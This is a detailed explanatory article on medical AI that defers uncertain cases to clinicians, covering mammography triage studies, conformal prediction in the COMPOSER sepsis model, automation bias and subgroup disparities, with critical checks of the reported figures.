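These frozen cutoffs transferred much better than the thyroid ones. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points on the validation exams and by 2.6 at the new sites. The share of exams cleared was 60.7% on test exams from the original sites and 63.0% at the new ones. However, all eight sites belong to one national programme, and the test covered only the three main makes of mammography machine. The data also exclude interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a normal result. The sensitivities are therefore shares of the cancers that double reading found, and would be lower as shares of all cancers.

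### What each extra cleared exam costs

Lowering the target for the lower cutoff from 99% to 95% of cancers, with the upper cutoff fixed at 98%, raises the share of exams cleared from 44.5% to 73.8%. Specificity also rises, because a radiologist can't raise a false alarm on an exam the model has cleared. Sensitivity falls, and each step adds more missed cancers per additional exam cleared than the one before. In a programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the first step, from 44.5% to 53.1% cleared, adds about 2 missed cancers for every 10,000 additional exams cleared. The second adds about 5 and the third about 8.

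A team can recover some of that sensitivity by loosening the upper cutoff. With 73.8% of exams cleared, lowering the cutoff from 98% to 97% raises sensitivity from 88.3% to 89.0% and leaves specificity at 94.5%. Both are still above the radiologist's figures. Loosening the cutoff too far drops specificity below the radiologist's, as in the last row.

Sending more exams to the radiologist does not always help. The pair with both cutoffs at 99% clears only 44.5% of exams, yet it has slightly lower sensitivity and specificity than the chosen pair, which clears 63.0%. The same was true on the test exams from the original six sites. The differences are small, but they show why a pair of cutoffs has to be judged by the combined result of the model and the radiologist. With a strict upper cutoff, the model withholds warnings that would have caught cancers, and extra reading by the radiologist doesn't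 make up for them.

The ovarian study by Konuk and colleagues also found a best share of cases to defer, and they point out that this share depends on how good the doctors are. At unfamiliar hospitals, their model and doctors did best when the model deferred more cases. They also tried a design closer to double reading, in which the model and a less experienced doctor both assess each patient, and an expert makes the decision when they disagree or the model abstains. Results then depended less on the choice of uncertainty score and threshold, but the design took more of the doctors' time.

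### An explicit uncertainty score in Dutch screening

Leibig's model replaced one reader's decision on the exams it cleared. A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom at Radboud University Medical Center tested a design in which the model replaces both readers and can recall women by itself. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the press release for the team's paper in *Radiology*, describes a dataset of 41,469 exams from one screening unit in Utrecht, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. The team chose thresholds using exams from half the women and tested them on exams from the other half.

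The design has one threshold for uncertainty and another for the probability of cancer. If uncertainty is above its threshold, two radiologists read the exam as usual. Otherwise the model recalls the woman or clears her, depending on whether the probability is above its threshold. According to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the paper, the team looked for the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest exams to radiologists while detecting at least as many cancers as double reading, with no more recalls. They tried eight uncertainty scores, and only three let the model decide any exams while meeting both conditions.

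| | Double reading | Model and radiologists | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% | 0% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 | similar |
| Recalls per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.7 | 52.8 |

The best uncertainty score was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region in the exam. The model's AUROC was 0.96 on exams with low uncertainty and 0.87 on the rest. Its sensitivity on the low-uncertainty exams was 85.4%, close to the 88.9% of double reading at the same specificity. In these exams, the model missed only one cancer that the radiologists had found at screening.

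Simpler scores like this one did at least as well as more elaborate ones, much as in the thyroid study. Part of the large advantage over ignoring uncertainty probably comes from a difference in design rather than from the uncertainty score. The design that ignored uncertainty cleared the exams with the lowest cancer scores, and it had to send 91.1% of exams to radiologists. Because it only cleared exams, it could miss cancers that radiologists would have found but couldn't find any that they missed, so a single cancer with a low score limited how many exams it could clear. The Dutch design can offset a missed cancer by recalling a woman whose cancer the radiologists missed.

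How much a programme can automate also depends on how many additional missed cancers it will accept. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated different rules on 122,969 Norwegian exams that an AI system had scored from 1 to 10. Automatically clearing exams scored 1 to 5 halved the reading workload and reduced detection only from 61 to 60 cancers per 10,000 exams. Clearing those scored 1 to 9 reduced it to 53.

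The Dutch model would have made 19% of all recalls without a radiologist. RSNA quotes Verboom as saying that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and that it may be more acceptable for radiologists to check the model's recalls too. The model recalls about 4.5 per 1,000 exams, so checking these would raise the share of exams that radiologists read only from 61.9% to about 62.4%. Checking the exams the model clears as well would bring that share back to 100%.

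All the Dutch exams came from one unit and one manufacturer's machines, and the team did not measure reading time. In an interview with AJMC (2025), Verboom said the figures probably would not apply directly in countries such as the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each exam.

### The Vara system in routine use

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the use of a commercial version of Leibig's system at 12 German sites. The PRAIM study covered 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the Vara viewer, which displayed the normal tags and the warnings. At least one reader used it for 260,739 women, and the remaining women formed the control group.

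Vara had set the cutoffs on earlier German data so that the model would tag 60% of exams as normal and trigger a warning on 1.5%. In use, it tagged 56.7% as normal and triggered a warning on 1.5%. With this many exams, sampling error is under a tenth of a point, so the 3-point shortfall probably reflects a real difference between the earlier data and the new exams. The shortfall is still small, considering that Vara replaced the underlying models three times during the study.

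The pooled 56.7% is the figure to use for coverage. The model tagged 59.4% of the AI group's exams as normal but only 53.3% of the control group's, because some radiologists read the normal-tagged exams in the Vara viewer and then switched to other software for the rest.

#### Cancers below the lower cutoff

In PRAIM, two radiologists read every exam, including those the model tagged as normal, so the study can show how many cancers the lower cutoff would have missed. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 exams tagged as normal, or 1.7 per 10,000. Those 45 were 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers found in the study, about half the 3% miss rate that Leibig's chosen cutoff allowed on validation data.

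The count leaves out cancers that the radiologists also missed, and a normal tag might make them less careful. Among normal-tagged exams, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. The difference is worrying, but it is based on only 20 cancers in the AI group and 25 in the control group, and the radiologists' habit of switching viewers could have produced it. They also recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%), which would be surprising if they were reading carelessly. Follow-up over two to three years should show how many cancers both the model and the radiologists missed.

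Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged exams. In the AI group, 20 of the detected cancers would have been missed and 1,905 recalls avoided, or about 95 recalls for each missed cancer. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer exams to read, but they already spent less time on normal-tagged exams (39 seconds on average, against 67 for the others), so their reading time would have fallen by about 43%.

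#### Warnings above the upper cutoff

Leibig's simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every warning, but in PRAIM they accepted fewer than half. The software showed 2,233 warnings to radiologists who had called the exam normal, and they changed their minds in 1,077 cases. These cases led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. More than a third of these recalls found a cancer, compared with about one in seven recalls in the AI group as a whole. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 women whose warnings the radiologists rejected also had cancer.

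After adjusting for which radiologists used the viewer and for the model's tags, the researchers estimated cancer detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with the system and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have caused harm in some of the women. Radiologists chose when to use the system, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The study also tested only one pair of cutoff targets, so it can't show whether another pair would have done better.

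#### When the machine's software changes

Not every screening programme can count on the steady warning rate seen in PRAIM. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested another company's model, Mia, on 55,916 exams from a Scottish screening service. At the company's preset decision threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service recalled 5.0%. Mia ranked exams well (AUROC 0.95), so the problem was the threshold.

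The researchers plotted recalls by month and found that the rate roughly tripled on each machine after an update to the machine's own software. The radiologists' performance did not get worse. The company had to set separate thresholds for images taken before (0.27) and after (0.43) the update, which brought recalls down to 13.0%.

Mia had a single cutoff. In a system with two, the same upward drift in scores would reduce the share of exams cleared and produce many more warnings. A hospital can track both figures daily without waiting for diagnoses, and would probably notice a change as large as the Scottish one within weeks.

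### Whether radiologists read deferred exams as well as before

The German and Dutch simulations used radiologists' actual decisions on the deferred exams, so they account for those exams being harder than average. But the radiologists made those decisions while reading ordinary lists, with easy exams mixed in and nothing to indicate that a model had abstained.

Deferral would change the mix of exams that radiologists read. In PRAIM, the exams without a normal tag contained 14.2 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.2 among all exams. In the Dutch study, cancers were about as common in deferred exams as in the others, but radiologists would have recalled about 31 women per 1,000 exams they read, up from 24. Radiologists may look harder if they expect more cancer, or they may tire sooner without easy exams to break up the list.

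Two experiments tested how people respond when they are told that a model has abstained, and they found opposite effects. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 lay participants whether there was an animal in wildlife photographs, all of which a model had deferred. Accuracy was 58.4% when participants were told nothing about the model and 61.9% when they were told that it had deferred. The researchers think the message made people concentrate. Also showing the model's uncertain prediction removed most of the benefit, because people followed it when it was wrong.

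The same experiment showed how much human and model errors can overlap. Participants who did not see the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had misclassified, which is no better than guessing. Deferring the misclassified photographs therefore gains little, however well the model's uncertainty estimates identify them.

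In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these, and the clinicians decided which to treat. Everyone first worked on three cases without AI. In six further cases, one group saw all the model's predictions, including wrong ones. For the other group, the software withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

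| Decisions where the model was wrong or withheld its prediction | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the model abstained instead of giving a wrong answer, clinicians no longer gave extra unneeded treatments, but they left out needed ones about as often. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took "the model defers" to mean that the condition was absent, even though all of them had ticked a box saying they understood that it did not mean this. The model's predictions for other conditions may also have drawn their attention away from the ones it deferred on. In an exploratory comparison, omissions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among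 those who had. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue might explain part of the increase.

Screening resembles the wildlife task in that the reader answers a single question and has no other predictions to consider. The Vara viewer also follows the design that worked best in that task, since it doesn't show which way the model leans on a deferred exam before the radiologist has decided. But unlike Jabbour's participants, Bondi's were not clinicians. The gain in Leibig's simulation would disappear if radiologists missed another 73 of the 2,793 cancers, so part of the effect that Jabbour found would be enough to erase it.

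### Which women the model defers

RSNA reports that the Dutch model was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so it deferred their exams more often. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because dense tissue and tumours both appear white on a mammogram. When the model defers, two radiologists read the exam, which is the care all women get today. Women with dense breasts therefore lose nothing directly, but they are less likely to benefit if the model catches cancers that radiologists miss.

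The exams the model does not defer pose a greater danger. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. Stricter thresholds raised average accuracy on all five, but they helped most in groups where the model was already accurate. On one text dataset, halving the share of cases the model answered raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. On a dataset of photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

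Their chest X-ray example shows how this can happen. The task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often drain with a tube. A model can learn to treat the tube as a sign of fluid, and then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet. By the retention rule, accuracy for these patients falls if the threshold keeps a larger share of the wrong calls than of the right ones, even if accuracy rises for everyone else. On the X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

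*Unequal Uncertainty (2025)* adds that models tend to be more uncertain about patients from groups under-represented in the data, so abstention can also leave clinicians to decide more of those patients' cases unaided. Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy in every group if they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups without abstention. That training requires a record of each patient's group, which developers don't always have.

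The German results show no sign of an overall disadvantage for women with dense breasts. In PRAIM, detection rose by 18.7% among women with dense breasts and by 16.6% among women without them. Detection rose by 12.1% among women in their fifties and by 22.6% among those in their sixties, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Leibig and colleagues found no subgroup in which sensitivity fell significantly.

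These comparisons cover the model and the radiologists together, and radiologists still read every exam in PRAIM. If the model cleared exams alone, the share of cancers it clears in each group would be the main figure to monitor. PRAIM found only 45 such cancers among more than 460,000 women, so dividing them by both age and breast density would leave about 11 per group, enough to detect only a very large difference.

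## Sepsis alerts: abstaining on unfamiliar patients in a working hospital

Vara's software leaves a mammogram untagged when its score falls between two cutoffs. COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), instead abstains when a patient's data look unlike the examples it has stored, whatever the predicted risk would have been.

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Many hospitals run software that scans patient records for early signs, but frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore it. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model built to reduce false alarms. Every hour it estimates a patient's risk from vital signs, blood results and basic details such as age. It is designed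 to warn staff 4 to 48 hours before they would suspect sepsis themselves. The team trained it on emergency and intensive-care patients at UCSD, then tested it on other UCSD patients and on patients from Emory University Hospital.

### How COMPOSER recognises an unfamiliar patient

A neural network condenses each hour of a patient's record, called a window, into 40 numbers. COMPOSER compares these with two stored sets of examples from the training data, one septic and one non-septic. The comparison is a form of conformal prediction, which judges a new case by its rank among known ones. An invented set of 20 septic examples is enough to show the steps:

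1. Put the new patient's window together with the 20 examples and measure how similar each of the 21 is to the other 20. COMPOSER uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Adding up the 20 similarities and reversing the sign gives a strangeness score. Suppose the new patient's score is −11.2.
2. Count the stored examples that are at least as strange. If 3 of the 20 score −11.2 or higher, the patient's p-value is 3/20, or 0.15.
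3. Compare the p-value with a chosen level ε, which is 0.05 in COMPOSER. The patient fits the septic set because 0.15 is above 0.05.
4. Repeat the test with the non-septic set. If the patient fits neither set, mark the window as indeterminate and give no risk score.

Four invented patients show the possible results:

| Patient | p-value, septic set | p-value, non-septic set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
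| A | 0.15 | 0 | Risk score |
| B | 0 | 0.45 | Risk score |
| C | 0.25 | 0.30 | Risk score |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | Indeterminate |

Patient C resembles both sets, so the case may well be ambiguous, but COMPOSER still gives a score. A standard conformal classifier would instead report every class the patient fits, which means "septic" for A, "non-septic" for B, both for C and neither for D.

### What the 5% level guarantees

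The level ε limits how often the test rejects a patient who belongs in the set. If a new septic patient and the 20 stored septic examples are exchangeable, the new patient is equally likely to hold any of the 21 ranks. The usual formula counts the new patient too, so the p-value in the example would be (3 + 1)/(20 + 1). The test then wrongly rejects the new patient only if they rank as the strangest of the 21, which has a chance of 1/21, or 4.8%. COMPOSER's formula leaves the new patient out, so the test also rejects a patient who ranks second strangest, and the chance is 9.5%. With 1,000 stored examples, the chances under the two formulas are almost the same, at 5.0% and 5.1%.

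For a standard conformal classifier, this argument leads to the guarantee

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − ε

where Y is the patient's true class and C(X) is the set of classes the classifier reports. The true class is missing from the set only when the patient looks strange beside others of the same class. Because only ranks matter, the guarantee holds however good or bad the underlying model is. A poor model meets it by reporting both classes for most patients.

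The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of the definite answers. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives two ways for a yes-or-no classifier to meet a 90% target. It could name the right class for 80 patients in 100, name the wrong one for 10 and report both for 10. Or it could report both for 90 patients and name the wrong class for the other 10, so every definite answer is wrong. The guarantee also applies to all patients together rather than to each disease. In the paper's test on skin lesions, the prediction sets met the overall target but included the correct diagnosis too rarely when the lesion was melanoma.

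It also averages over many possible calibration sets (the known cases that supply the ranks), whereas a hospital usually calibrates once. A single small set can miss the target by chance, as a percentile threshold can. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) recommends a stricter formula that applies to one calibration set. For 200 cases and a 90% target, the formula guarantees only about 86%, with 95% confidence.

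### Two reference sets, two rejection rates

COMPOSER breaks the exchangeability assumption by design, because the team selected its stored examples instead of drawing them at random. They limited how much data an example could be missing and how wrong the model's prediction for it could be, and chose the limits that gave the best F2 score, which weights sensitivity more heavily than PPV. Ordinary patients have messier records than these examples, so more than 5% of them fail the test.

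| | Non-septic windows rejected | Septic windows rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (three cohorts) | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments (three cohorts) | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

If the septic examples had been a random sample, only about 5% of new septic windows would have failed. Both ranges for septic windows are higher than that, and both include patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, so a change of hospital cannot be the main reason. How often COMPOSER abstains therefore depends on both ε and the choice of examples. A hospital that wanted fewer abstentions could relax either one.

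Having two sets lets the developers treat the classes differently, even though COMPOSER does not know which class a new patient belongs to. Accepting septic examples with more missing data broadens the septic set, so fewer septic windows fail. Tightening the limits for the non-septic set makes more non-septic windows fail. But a window passes if it fits either set, so a broader septic set also lets through more non-septic patients who resemble septic ones, probably the patients most likely to set off false alarms. The two rejection rates are therefore not fully independent, although Shashikumar and colleagues say they can be controlled independently.

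### A 95% target that reached 85% in another cohort

The conformal guarantee can fail when new patients come from elsewhere, as happened in a study of pancreatic cancer. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) used gene activity to sort tumours into two subtypes that respond differently to chemotherapy. They developed the classifier on 140 tumours from one US research collection and tested it on 150 from another. They tried four conformal methods, each meant to produce sets that contain the true subtype 95% of the time. The sets contained it 85% of the time with three of the methods and 78% with the fourth.

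The team then changed the calibration tumours while testing on the second collection. For the basic method, the table gives the share of sets that contained the true subtype, followed by the abstention rate in brackets. The model abstained when a set contained both subtypes or neither.

| Calibration tumours | 95% target | 90% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 from the first collection | 84.7% (0.7%) | 84.7% (0.7%) | 84.7% (0.7%) |
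| 70 from the first collection | 93.3% (20.0%) | 82.0% (8.0%) | 76.7% (16.7%) |
| 37 from the second collection | 98.4% (60.9%) | 97.3% (49.5%) | 89.3% (6.5%) |

The evidence is mixed on what caused the shortfall, though Yasar and colleagues conclude that it was the difference between the collections and not the small calibration set. The basic method calibrates each subtype separately, and only nine of the first 21 tumours were of the rarer subtype. A cutoff at the highest of nine scores can guarantee only 9/10, or 90%, even if the patients in both collections were alike. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 tumours of each subtype. With 70 calibration tumours, the result was 93.3%, and with 150 test tumours, a gap that small from the target could be due to chance.

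Another method, which pools all 21 tumours, gives better evidence of a real shift. That is just enough tumours for a 95% guarantee, but its prediction sets contained the correct answer only 85.3% of the time. If the two collections had been exchangeable, there would have been about a 5% chance of a result that low. The basic method's shortfalls at the 90% and 80% targets with 70 tumours also suggest a shift.

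Calibrating on tumours from the second collection restored the guarantee without retraining the classifier, but at the 95% target the model then abstained on 61% of cases. Yasar and colleagues suggest a target of 80 to 90% instead, with experts reviewing the abstentions. When Mehrtens and colleagues moved a breast-cancer model to new clinics, the guarantee also failed until they recalibrated on 1,000 local images. Recalibrating needs local diagnoses, which are uncertain for the pancreatic tumours because two published ways of assigning the subtypes agreed on only 71% of the second collection.

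### Hourly predictions and whole patients

COMPOSER makes a new prediction every hour, so its coverage per prediction differs from its coverage per patient. A patient whose data look unfamiliar at 9 a.m. may get a score at 10 a.m., once new blood results arrive. The model rejected 6.5 to 13.9% of septic windows, but a median of only 1.1% of septic patients had every septic window rejected.

Septic patients in Emory's intensive care unit (ICU) had about seven septic windows each on average. If COMPOSER rejected 13% of windows independently, the chance of it rejecting all seven would be less than one in a million. The actual chance of a patient having every window rejected is far higher, because missing results tend to stay missing from one hour to the next, which clusters rejections in the same patients, and because some patients have only one or two windows.

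Per-patient coverage does not measure delay. If the model rejects a patient's first three windows and raises an alarm on the fourth, the patient counts as covered, but staff get the alarm three hours late. In UCSD's emergency departments, COMPOSER's alarm typically came 2.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, so a short run of rejections could eliminate that lead.

Repetition affects sensitivity in the same way. COMPOSER flagged 78.9% of septic windows in Emory's ICU but gave at least one alarm in time for 91.3% of septic patients. False alarms also accumulate with repetition. Emory's ICU patients had about 41 windows each, so a rate of 0.043 false alarms per hour comes to nearly two per patient.

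Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured the difference for a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. They analysed the same 31,951 hospital stays in two ways:

| | One result per stay | Every prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
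| False alarms per true alarm | 6 | 24 |

The per-stay analysis makes the model look better than it would at the bedside, where nobody knows in advance who will develop sepsis or when. For patients who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For the others, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but most of those stays are short, which leaves less time for a false alarm. The weakness of the per-prediction analysis is that its results depend on how early an alarm can come and still count as correct.

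When Tuttle and colleagues muted the Epic model for eight hours after each alarm, its AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that in patients who later developed sepsis, early false alarms muted the later, correct ones. The COMPOSER team assumed a six-hour mute in their tests, so a hospital that adopts the model should measure how many timely alarms the mute suppresses.

### Fewer false alarms at a second hospital

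The UCSD team set COMPOSER's decision thresholds for 80% sensitivity per window at UCSD, then froze the model and thresholds before testing at Emory. Sensitivity at Emory was 78.9% in intensive care and 70.5% in the emergency department. The team's baseline was an ordinary neural network that uses the same inputs but never abstains.

| Emory intensive care | Baseline | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.910 | 0.925 |
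| Specificity | 67.0% | 90.7% |
| False alarms per patient per hour | 0.296 | 0.043 |
| False alarms per day in a 20-bed unit | 142 | 21 |
| PPV | 23.0% | 24.3% |

False alarms fell by 85.5%, but PPV rose by only 1.3 points. For PPV to change so little, true alarms would have to fall by about 84%, which is impossible if both models ran at about 80% sensitivity, as the team intended.

The baseline's reported PPV of 23.0% does not fit the other figures. Only 3% of windows were septic, so with a specificity of 67.0%, even a model that caught every septic window would have a PPV of 3.0 / (3.0 + 0.33 × 97.0), or 8.6%. At 80% sensitivity, it would be 7%. The reported PPV must either come from a different way of counting or be a mistake.

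The same calculation for COMPOSER gives 21%. Leaving out rejected windows raises this to about 24%, close to the reported figure, because COMPOSER rejects a larger share of non-septic windows than of septic ones, which makes sepsis more common among the rest. PPV therefore roughly tripled when counted per window. The emergency-department results remain puzzling because COMPOSER's sensitivity and specificity there imply a PPV of 27%, but Shashikumar and colleagues report 13.4%.

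#### How much of the gain came from abstaining

The baseline differs from COMPOSER in more than abstention. COMPOSER has a layer that gives older measurements less weight. At the layer's starting setting, a blood result from 24 hours ago gets about 54% of the weight of a new one. The training settings also list a domain classifier, which developers usually add so that a network represents patients from different hospitals in similar ways.

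Judging roughly from the rejection rates, abstention alone probably does not explain the gain. The baseline wrongly flagged 33.0% of non-septic windows and COMPOSER 9.3%, a difference of 23.7 points. COMPOSER rejected at most 27.8% of non-septic windows in any ICU cohort. For abstention to account for the whole difference, at least 85% of the rejected windows would have to be ones that the baseline wrongly flagged, although it flagged only a third of non-septic windows overall. The other changes to the network probably contributed too, and running COMPOSER on the same patients without its abstention step would show how much.

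### Deaths before and after the alerts began

COMPOSER went live in UCSD's two emergency departments on 7 December 2022. When a patient's score passes the decision threshold, a nurse who opens the patient's chart sees an alert. The nurse can reply that no infection is suspected, that treatment is under way, or that they will tell a doctor immediately.

A rejected window has no score and triggers no alert, so to the nurse it looks the same as a low-risk one. Nobody receives the deferred case, unlike in the breast-screening designs, where a radiologist must decide on each deferred exam. The patient gets the usual care. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating the cases that lack data, for which the software could recommend more blood tests.

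*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports on 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 before COMPOSER's launch and 1,152 in the five months after it. In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before the launch and 9.5% after. A statistical model based on earlier trends, the season and the mix of patients predicted mortality of 11.4% without COMPOSER (95% interval 9.8 to 13.0%). The observed rate was 1.9 points lower, which corresponds to 22 fewer deaths. After the launch, 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended treatments, against an expected 48.4%.

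Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, and more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The study had no control group from the same months, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

The number of alerts is another reason to doubt that they prevented 22 deaths. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, and about 240 patients a month had sepsis. If one alert in five was right, as in the earlier emergency-department tests, about 225 alerts over the whole period were for patients with sepsis. Preventing 22 deaths among at most 225 people would mean saving at least about one in ten, when only about one in nine was expected to die. The alerts may have been more accurate in use than in testing,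 or may have reached patients at higher risk than average. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the project may have made staff more alert to sepsis in general.

None of this shows whether ε = 0.05 was a good choice. The hospital used the same model and abstention rule for every patient after the launch, and the main paper gives no abstention rate. The before-and-after comparison evaluates the alerts, staff training and new nursing routine together. To learn about the threshold, a hospital would have to compare different values of ε, or at least record what the rejected windows would have scored and which of those patients turned out to have sepsis.

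### Monitoring the abstention rate

UCSD monitors COMPOSER with a dashboard that checks whether the typical value of every input stays within limits taken from the training data. The team also recalculates sensitivity and PPV every two weeks. If performance drops below set levels, the agreed plan is to retrain the model. That had not happened by the time of the study.

The abstention rate could serve as a third check that needs no diagnoses. *Making AI Algorithms Safer*, a post by COMPOSER's developers, proposes tracking the rate weekly or monthly and updating the model when it changes. Suppose a department sees 1,900 patients a week and the model normally abstains on 15% of them, counting one window per patient. The weekly rate would typically vary by about 0.8 percentage points by chance, so a jump to 18% would stand out. A new laboratory system that stopped sending some results would probably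 show up this way.

Some changes would barely affect the rejection rate. If sepsis became twice as common in an ICU, rising from 3% to 6% of windows, the rejection rate would fall because COMPOSER rejects septic windows less often, but by less than half a percentage point. PPV per window would rise from about 21% to 35%. The rejection rate would also stay level if a new treatment changed how patients' data related to their risk but the data looked the same as before. The fortnightly check against diagnoses is still needed to catch changes like these.

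### A second look from a language model

COMPOSER's original test does not account for ambiguity, as patient C showed. Its successor, COMPOSER-LLM, keeps that test and adds a band of uncertain scores (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). It alerts staff immediately when the risk score is above 0.75 and sends no alert when it is below 0.5. For scores in between, it passes the case to Mixtral, an open language model from 2023, instead of to a clinician.

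Mixtral searches the patient's notes for about 50 signs and symptoms. A separate calculation uses the findings to rank sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. The system sends an alert if sepsis is among the top five and Mixtral has found a suspected bacterial infection. Asking Mixtral directly whether the patient had sepsis worked much worse, with sensitivity and PPV both about 35%.

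The original COMPOSER, with a single decision threshold of 0.6, had a sensitivity of 72.9% and a PPV of 22.6% on patients from late 2023. The new system had a sensitivity of 72.1% and a PPV of 52.9%. *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* shows how the results change with the upper end of the band:

| Scores sent to Mixtral | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.60 | 82.5% | 24.9% |
| 0.5–0.65 | 78.4% | 30.6% |
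| 0.5–0.70 | 73.9% | 38.4% |
| **0.5–0.75** | **72.1%** | **52.9%** |
| 0.5–0.80 | 65.1% | 64.5% |

With a wider band, more alerts need Mixtral's agreement, which removes false alarms but also some true ones. Moving the upper end from 0.70 to 0.75 raised PPV by 14.5 points and lowered sensitivity by 1.8. The next step raised PPV by 11.6 points but lowered sensitivity by 7.0. These results come from the same patients as the headline figures, so the choice of 0.75 may look slightly better than it is. A later test on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024 found a sensitivity of 70.8% and a PPV of 58.2%, which is reassuring.

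The scoring rule is a bigger problem. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis was ranked first. In use, a patient without sepsis could trigger an alert with sepsis ranked third, and the published PPV would not include that false alarm. The true PPV is therefore probably lower, but the difference can't be calculated from the paper's figures.

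Sensitivity is also likely to be lower across the whole department, because the study included only patients whose score had passed 0.5 at least once. It therefore left out anyone with sepsis whom COMPOSER never scored that high or whose windows it always rejected. The 2024 test did not show alerts to nurses, so it could not measure any effect on treatment or survival.
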